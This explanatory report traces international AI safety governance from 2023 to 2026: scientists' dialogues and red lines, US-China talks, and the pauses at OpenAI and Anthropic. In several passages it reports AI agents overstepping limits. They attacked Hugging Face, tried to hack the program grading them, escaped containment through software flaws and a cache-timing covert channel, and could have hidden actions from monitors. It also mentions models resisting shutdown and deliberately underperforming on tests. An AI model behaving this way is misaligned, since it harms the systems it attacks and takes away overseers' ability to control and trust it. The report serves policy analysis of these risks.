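The Shanghai signatories proposed three measures. The first, compulsory safety evaluation and monitoring by developers, repeated a proposal from the Venice statement. The second was a set of red lines that states could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. By calling for verifiable red lines, the signatories tacitly admitted that the ones drawn in Beijing were hard to verify. The third measure, which was new, was research on systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start rather than added later.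 This resembles the 1975 principle that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design. But the biologists already knew roughly how to weaken a bacterium, while the Shanghai group was asking researchers to discover how to build an AI system that is safe by design.

The participants signed the text on the sidelines of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and it became known in China as the Shanghai Consensus, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The 2023 statement had already included a demand for sufficient human control, so Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* was too generous in describing the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

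### A narrower statement from London

A fifth dialogue followed at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names all four founders among the signatories. The signatories concentrated on people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control over AI systems only briefly, as a future danger.

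The London statement contains a testable forecast, unlike the 2023 sentence on extinction. The signatories wrote that, on current trends, groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities within a year that only states had previously possessed. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could prevent harm to whole societies.

The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, though the text does not use the phrase "red line". They wanted this in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest models so that developers would not judge them alone. Delaying a release is a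 smaller demand than shutting down every copy and is much easier for a government to impose. Two months later, the American government was already restricting individual releases.

### Pugwash and the 1975 conference

The dialogues have a model older than the 1975 conference. The signatories in Beijing recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet as human beings rather than as citizens of rival states. About thirty met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meetings continued for decades. Gardels credits them with influencing several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests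 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The influence of the Pugwash meetings on arms control treaties is uncertain. Governments had their own reasons to sign, and the test ban of 1963 came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides. Scientists who explained ideas to officials at Pugwash may have improved the treaties without being the reason governments agreed to them.

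The biologists of 1975 were making rules for their own experiments, and they had begun a moratorium without any government's help. The scientists at Pugwash did not control nuclear weapons, so they could only persuade the states that did and provide a channel for technical discussion when official relations were bad. The dialogues resemble Pugwash in this respect. Neither Bengio nor Yao can stop a training run at companies such as OpenAI or Alibaba, so observing the signatories' own laboratories would reveal almost nothing about whether the red lines worked.

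The Pugwash scientists had to persuade governments, which owned the nuclear weapons and could promise to limit them. Private companies train most frontier AI models, so scientists must first persuade governments, which must then constrain the companies. Checking compliance may also be harder. Instruments in one country can detect a nuclear explosion in another, yet the 1963 treaty still left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A model that crosses the replication line inside a data centre gives off no comparable signal. The verification research proposed in Venice is meant to provide other ways to check compliance, and without it a treaty would depend largely on trust.

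### The Singapore Consensus

All four founders of the dialogues also sit on the steering committee of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which was published on 8 May after the government of Singapore brought together researchers from several countries in April. It is less demanding than the dialogues and, like the Puerto Rico agenda of 2015, lists research problems without prohibiting anything. It covers how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems, and how to monitor and control them once they are running.

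A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revision, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July. The organisers sent a draft to the committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in their individual capacities. None of the first four IDAIS statements involved so many people from competing companies.

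The contributors could agree partly because they looked for subjects on which rivals lose little by cooperating. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information about safety. AI companies might similarly share methods for checking risks, or agree on what level of risk is too high, without revealing how they make their models more capable. The agenda also leaves out research on policy, so the contributors did not have to agree on who should regulate AI.

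The revision lists "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority. Two years after Beijing, many of the same scientists still regarded the definition of a testable line as unfinished work. They also wanted secure access for outside examiners and evaluations that remain valid when a model detects that it is being tested. They noted that test results can depend heavily on the tools and memory an examiner gives the model, so reports should describe the whole setup. They estimated that models with published weights were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, a dangerous ability discovered in a closed model might appear within a year in an open one, which nobody can withdraw.

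The contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, because preventing misuse had not been enough. It includes faster software repairs and better incident reporting. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Two of its ten principles are to give an agent only the access its task requires and to make sure people can interrupt it. These two are closer to the precautions of 1975 than any of the red lines are, because an engineer can apply them to a particular system today.

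The Singapore Consensus also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger reasons to use them. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, it does not make funding conditional on compliance.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and former heads of state.

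The call does not specify the lines. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, gives bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or for mass surveillance as examples. Both are rules for the people who use AI, whereas the Beijing lines apply to the systems. A state could ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons without first working out how to test a model that conceals its abilities. Leaving the list open helped the organisers gather a broad group, but it left governments to negotiate what the lines should be, which is the hardest part.

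The Global Call's timetable was ambitious. It gave rival states fifteen months to agree on red lines and how to enforce them. The NIH Guidelines came twenty-three months after the biologists' letter of July 1974, even though a single agency was writing rules for researchers it already funded. Governments also did not share the campaigners' priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations for an intergovernmental meeting in 2026 that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI above it.

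On 13 October 2026, eleven weeks before the Global Call's deadline, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, were still asking for an international body. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), it would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to isolate such models from outside networks, much as the biologists of 1975 had wanted strict containment at first. The letter was narrower than the Global Call and more practical, since an inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet. Yann LeCun, who has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, did not sign it. Four days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said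 that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

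## What China and the United States did after the scientists' dialogues

Andrew Yao, a founder of the dialogues, helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China set up in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names two more of the association's leaders, Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xue signed the Beijing red lines and chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Zeng signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and, later, the first dialogue's statement.

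Some signatories therefore have an official channel to the Chinese government. It is much harder to tell how far officials follow their advice, because Chinese ministries seldom explain who persuaded them. The dialogues probably did not introduce Beijing to the idea of losing control of AI. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng briefed the same meeting and warned that AI might cause human extinction. He may well have influenced officials, but he could already reach them without a joint statement with Western scientists.

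### Company promises and the government's framework

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises draw more on the Seoul commitments of May 2024 than on the red lines, but they are weaker than the Seoul commitments because the companies did not promise to define a level of risk at which they would stop. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all scored badly on safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

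The Chinese government's language changed more. Technical Committee 260, which writes China's standards for cybersecurity and AI, published the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024, six months after the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials in Beijing. It listed AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and seeks power as a future danger, which overlaps with two of the five red lines. In the second edition, a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

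The third edition came out in September 2026. MIRI quotes the committee as writing that AI had already shown a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of AI outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". The committee named deception and disobedience as risks, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly on tests.

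The framework now covers similar subjects to the red lines, but it is guidance rather than law, and its instructions are much weaker. The red lines forbid specific things and put the burden of proof on developers, whereas a company can claim to have shown the attention and vigilance the framework calls for without changing any of its projects.

The overlap is weak evidence that the committee borrowed from the dialogues. Researchers had written about self-replication, power seeking and deception for years before the scientists met in Beijing, so the committee could have taken all three from that work. The third edition's use of industry reports suggests that the behaviour of the models was another source.

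### Two readings of Beijing's concern

MIRI takes official statements like these as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. Its best example is a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in which Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It also cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

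MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and it compiled the statements to show that China might agree. The statements show that Chinese leaders can talk openly about loss of control. But several call for global governance under the United Nations, which China might want simply because it would have more say there than in arrangements led by Washington. Others come from Yao and Zeng. Nobody disputes their fears, but they do not speak for the government.

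Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, gave a different account in September 2026. He argued that the threat to humanity's existence is not central to Chinese AI policy. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but with less computing power and slower progress, so they believe runaway acceleration is technologically a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and on getting the rest of the economy to use AI. Neither group therefore has much reason to accept a slowdown, especially while China is trying to catch up.

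In Chan's view, Beijing worries most about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of its leaders, chatbots that say the wrong things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and a mass movement that could bring down the Communist Party. China's binding rules support this view. Developers must register most new public models with the government and get them through a series of tests before release. They must also label AI-generated content and limit how humanlike their chatbots are.

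China therefore already has a regulator that can keep a model off the market, which the dialogues asked for and most Western countries lack. It uses that power mainly against dangers other than replication and weapons. To enforce a red line on either, Beijing would need new tests more than new powers. The fact that it does not require such tests is better evidence of its priorities than any speech.

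The committee's remark about self-improvement is harder to reconcile with Chan's account, because a standards body would be unlikely to write that the trend had already appeared if policymakers all thought the prospect remote. Chan himself saw "limited signs" of a shift, most of which followed particular events. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was much better at cyberattacks, the head of China's main security agency issued a rare warning about infrastructure. An American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. State media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration cited the American breakouts when he warned of "extreme loss of control".

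Xi's July speech fits this pattern less well. He gave it within a week of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI says it did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The attack probably did not prompt his remark, then, though Mythos may have. On present evidence, Chan is right about what Beijing enforces, but official language has moved somewhat closer to the position MIRI describes.

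### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most specific promise between the two states came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government could keep this promise without relying on any company. It was also easy to make, because keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches had been American policy since 2022, and neither president had to give up a system that he was known to want.

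The agreement appears to have owed little to the red lines of that March. The presidents restricted their own chains of command, not the developers whom the red line on weapons would restrict. They also did not agree on a way to check compliance, and neither government could easily inspect the other's launch systems.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, though Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that they did not formalise it then. By July, former American officials were arguing for it, telling Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

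On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and afterwards said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. At their summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

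The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), a Chinese Ministry of Commerce official's explanation of the eighth round of talks, lists it seventh of ten items, between financial services and the extension of a tariff truce. Bessent and He lead the dialogue and held its first exchange during the trade talks. It therefore has two powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs could stop it.

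The channel would give Washington a way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident. The Hugging Face attack had made such an accident easy to imagine. Christopher LaRoche raised such a case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his view that a hotline could be a step in the right direction. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not need to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

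Earlier hotlines give reason to doubt that the new channel will work. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted that the plan for the new channel also left out private companies. A hotline between two governments will be of limited use if neither knows what a company's models are doing, and in July OpenAI had taken about a week to trace an attack by its own agents.

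The two governments also distrust each other over the technology. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's model). China called the charge groundless.

### What counts as an incident

The September agreement did not specify which events either side must report. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, the negotiators had been short of time and planned to take up concrete problems in November. The commentary proposed that they first agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a "major" one, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails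 to report. It also proposed bringing more countries into the discussion.

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has argued along similar lines for graded response levels instead of abstract red lines. For example, a model that hides an ability during a test might call for more testing by its developer, one that escapes onto the internet might call for a message to the other government, and one that damages a power grid might call for a joint shutdown. Officials could then respond to incidents without first agreeing on the exact point at which self-improvement becomes unacceptable. The biologists at Asilomar used a graded scale in 1975 for much the same reason.

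With a scale, unlike a red line, each step is only a little worse than the last, so a government that wants a model can always argue that the next step is still some way off. The 1976 Guidelines dealt with this by combining a scale of containment levels with a ban on some experiments regardless of containment. The Venice statement also combined the two ideas by pairing red lines with early-warning thresholds. Liu's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the bare list of red lines from Beijing than to the dialogues' later work.

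American experts were also wary of anything resembling a treaty. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October at which the former negotiator James Andrew Lewis said that arms control was not a suitable framework, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Chan suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side, for example on how to test a system that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

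### Shenzhen and the meeting due in November

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The scientists had asked for something similar in London in April. The American government, however, had already begun to restrict releases in June.

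Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This agreement covers far more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons but is much less well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Bessent did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

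The second round of the dialogue was separate from the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, described the second round as still due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave the date as 27 November and said that the two teams had been discussing the agenda and the list of participants. News coverage up to early December does not establish whether they met or, if so, what they agreed. The meeting may still have taken place, since officials might hold such talks without announcing a result.

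The rivalry continued. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry said that measures including such limits and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups went against the two leaders' consensus, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*.

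### How the scientists' influence might show

Rivalry and incidents explain most of what the two governments have done so far. Washington proposed the incident channel two months after the Hugging Face attack. Bessent said he wanted to avoid a misunderstanding with a competitor, and he insisted that American companies had to stay ahead. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But he also said at the White House that "whoever wins SI wins". A government with these concerns would have had reason to set up a hotline even if no scientist had signed a joint statement.

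The best evidence that scientists had made a difference would be a record linking policy to their work. The biologists' influence on NIH is easy to show because the agency adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules and said so. For AI, the equivalent would be a negotiating draft that took its thresholds from the Venice statement, or an official's testimony that Yao or Bengio had changed a minister's mind. The commentary from Yuyuan Tantian comes closest, since its writer had spoken to leading participants in unofficial talks between the two countries. But the writer did not connect any of the commentary's three proposals to those talks, and the scientists' dialogues are only some of the unofficial talks.

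Without documents, unusual details would be better evidence of the scientists' influence than shared vocabulary. Almost everyone now talks about human control, but far fewer people have proposed that countries without minimum safeguards should lose access to markets, or that outside experts should approve a developer's safety case before training continues. If either proposal appeared in Chinese regulations or in a text from the dialogue, it would probably not be a coincidence. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would give them an occasion to consider the safety case proposal.

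A limit on self-improving systems would be stronger evidence of scientists' influence if Beijing imposed it on DeepSeek or Alibaba while American companies remained free to continue, because rivalry would discourage such a limit. The same would be true of an American limit that China had not matched. The evidence would also be stronger if the rule dealt with a danger that had not yet made the news. By these standards, the first edition of the Chinese framework is the most interesting document so far, because the committee wrote about self-replication and power seeking almost two years before the Hugging Face attack. But it placed no burden on Chinese companies, and Beijing has not since made that passage a condition for releasing a model.

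## Calls to stop or slow AI development and the pauses of 2026

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no end date, unlike the six-month pause the institute had requested in 2023. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked only for the means to slow AI down. By then, OpenAI had stopped some of its work because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced further pauses that autumn.

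### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute wrote that a ban on developing superintelligence should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which the institute thinks could help people flourish. Under such a ban, a company could still develop a program that reads medical scans, for example.

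Neither condition specifies a threshold or who decides whether it has been met. A developer might claim scientific consensus once 60 per cent of researchers agreed, while an opponent might insist on 95 per cent. In the institute's polling, according to thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A campaign's own poll is weak evidence of how people would weigh a real ban against its drawbacks, but the gap is wide. The scientific condition is harder to meet, since experts have disagreed about superintelligence for decades and may never reach a consensus. Supporters may not mind, because they want developers to carry the burden of proof. The NIH Guidelines also put that burden on researchers, but specified what evidence would allow looser restrictions.

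The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total later passed 134,000.

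The ban has supporters on the left and the right, which makes it harder for politicians to dismiss as one party's cause. But very few signatories could halt a training run, and none of the frontier AI laws in Europe, California or New York contains such a ban. The institute's stated aim was to make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and the statement did better at that than as a draft for legislation.

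### A request from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had signatories with much more control over the work in question. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Its only request is for the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of automated AI development.

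The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. They did not list these tools, but one example would be the verification methods that participants in the Venice dialogue wanted researchers to develop.

Developers would also need to agree on what to measure. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI later suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls as models improve, so limiting how fast it falls would in effect limit how fast models improve. Rivals could trust the result only if outsiders calculated it on text the developer had not used in training.

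The wording also made the statement easier to sign. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could support preparing for a slowdown even if they thought one premature, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, signed on that basis, writing that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

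By the time the page listed 1,386 signatories, four founders of Anthropic besides Amodei had signed, as had OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind also signed.

The signatories were still a small minority at their companies. On the evening of 28 July, by a count that thezvi quotes, they made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. xAI was conspicuously missing. In akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved the same day, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests some employees thought signing was risky.

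Like the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium, the July 2026 signatories do the work they are worried about. The biologists promised to stop their own experiments, but none of these signatories promised to stop anything. An ordinary engineer could do little more than refuse a task or resign. Amodei could have halted training at Anthropic but asked for government help instead.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. In June, Anthropic had published a similar proposal by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", a timeline as vague as the one it gave in 2023 for independent review.

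In September 2026, Pachocki and Clark, senior figures at the two leading companies, wrote a paper on the danger of an intelligence explosion with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Hinton and Bengio are two of the industry's best-known critics.

### Amodei's plan and the president's accord

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees had, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of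 billions of dollars in damage.

He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so developers would have had little to study during the halt. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, models misbehaved in enough ways for researchers to make good use of an extra year or two. This is a reasonable account of why a slowdown would be more useful now, though the 2023 letter also asked for safety protocols and outside audits, which developers could have started immediately.

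Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

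Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would protect people from misuse by customers but not from the model itself, since the July break-in happened during testing.

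President Trump refused the proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing did not welcome it either. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Each also promised to make an independent board committee responsible for making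 sure staff fix any problems.

These acts are specific enough that an outsider can at least find out whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee. But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also did not limit the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

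In November, Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison is generous, because an auditor who reviews a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. He now wanted Congress to require both audits and embedded evaluators. Under the federal law he outlined, companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. A regulator could block a model that was too dangerous. Developers would also face speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

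A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They assumed that someone would build superintelligence, whereas the Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit it until scientists and the public were satisfied.

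### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

By then both companies had paused some of their work. Each chose for itself what to stop and when to start again.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Reason the company gave | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | Frontier models running code or internet-capable tools in research clusters | Different for each project | The Hugging Face break-in | Code execution in a more limited form, then projects one at a time |
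| 7 August, OpenAI | Some work on Astra, a model not yet released | Until each project met stricter security standards | It could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability | Projects that met the standards |
| Announced 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | The break-in and Astra's abilities | Smaller training runs and tests came first |
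| 20 September, OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training and internal use, without live internet |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Nothing known for version 6.1 |
| Announced 30 November, Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model; general release of some newer models | Training: at least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | Nothing by early December |

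OpenAI used the summer pauses to change how it monitors its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that continuously inspects a model's activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Employees can apply this standing rule without waiting for the company's leaders to announce a pause. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

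The September pause led to stricter containment. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its isolated environments, and they found ways to reach the internet through previously unknown software flaws. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information without any network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and restarted training on 1 October with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. This isolation is close to what the biologists of 1975 meant by physical containment.

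Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

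Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. The company continued its smaller research projects, which he acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

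Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is a specific example of the strict measures that the 2017 principle on recursive self-improvement required but did not define. But research on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety work and also make the model a better researcher. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

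Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the strongest case against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had also disclosed the delay on 26 October as one of the risks to investors in the filing for its stock market listing. The filing supports Anthropic's claim more than it undermines it, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble, and the blogger accepts that the company probably did move something. The filing also shows that the company had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a demonstration of his principles.

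### What prompted the pauses

The July pause almost certainly did not result from *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI stopped the affected work immediately after learning of the break-in, and the employees published the statement a week after the company disclosed the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

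OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause, the break-in and the evidence about Astra. The second came from its safety framework, which sets a threshold for critical hacking ability. The framework seems to have worked as intended, because OpenAI slowed down when it could not rule out a danger it had defined beforehand. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. Any influence from the 2023 statements would have been indirect, through the Seoul commitments and the pressure on companies to publish frameworks. But OpenAI published its first framework before Seoul, and the break-in alone might have made it pause.

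The September pause followed another escape. OpenAI then began training offline, nearly two weeks before about 400 scientists demanded similar isolation in their letter of 13 October.

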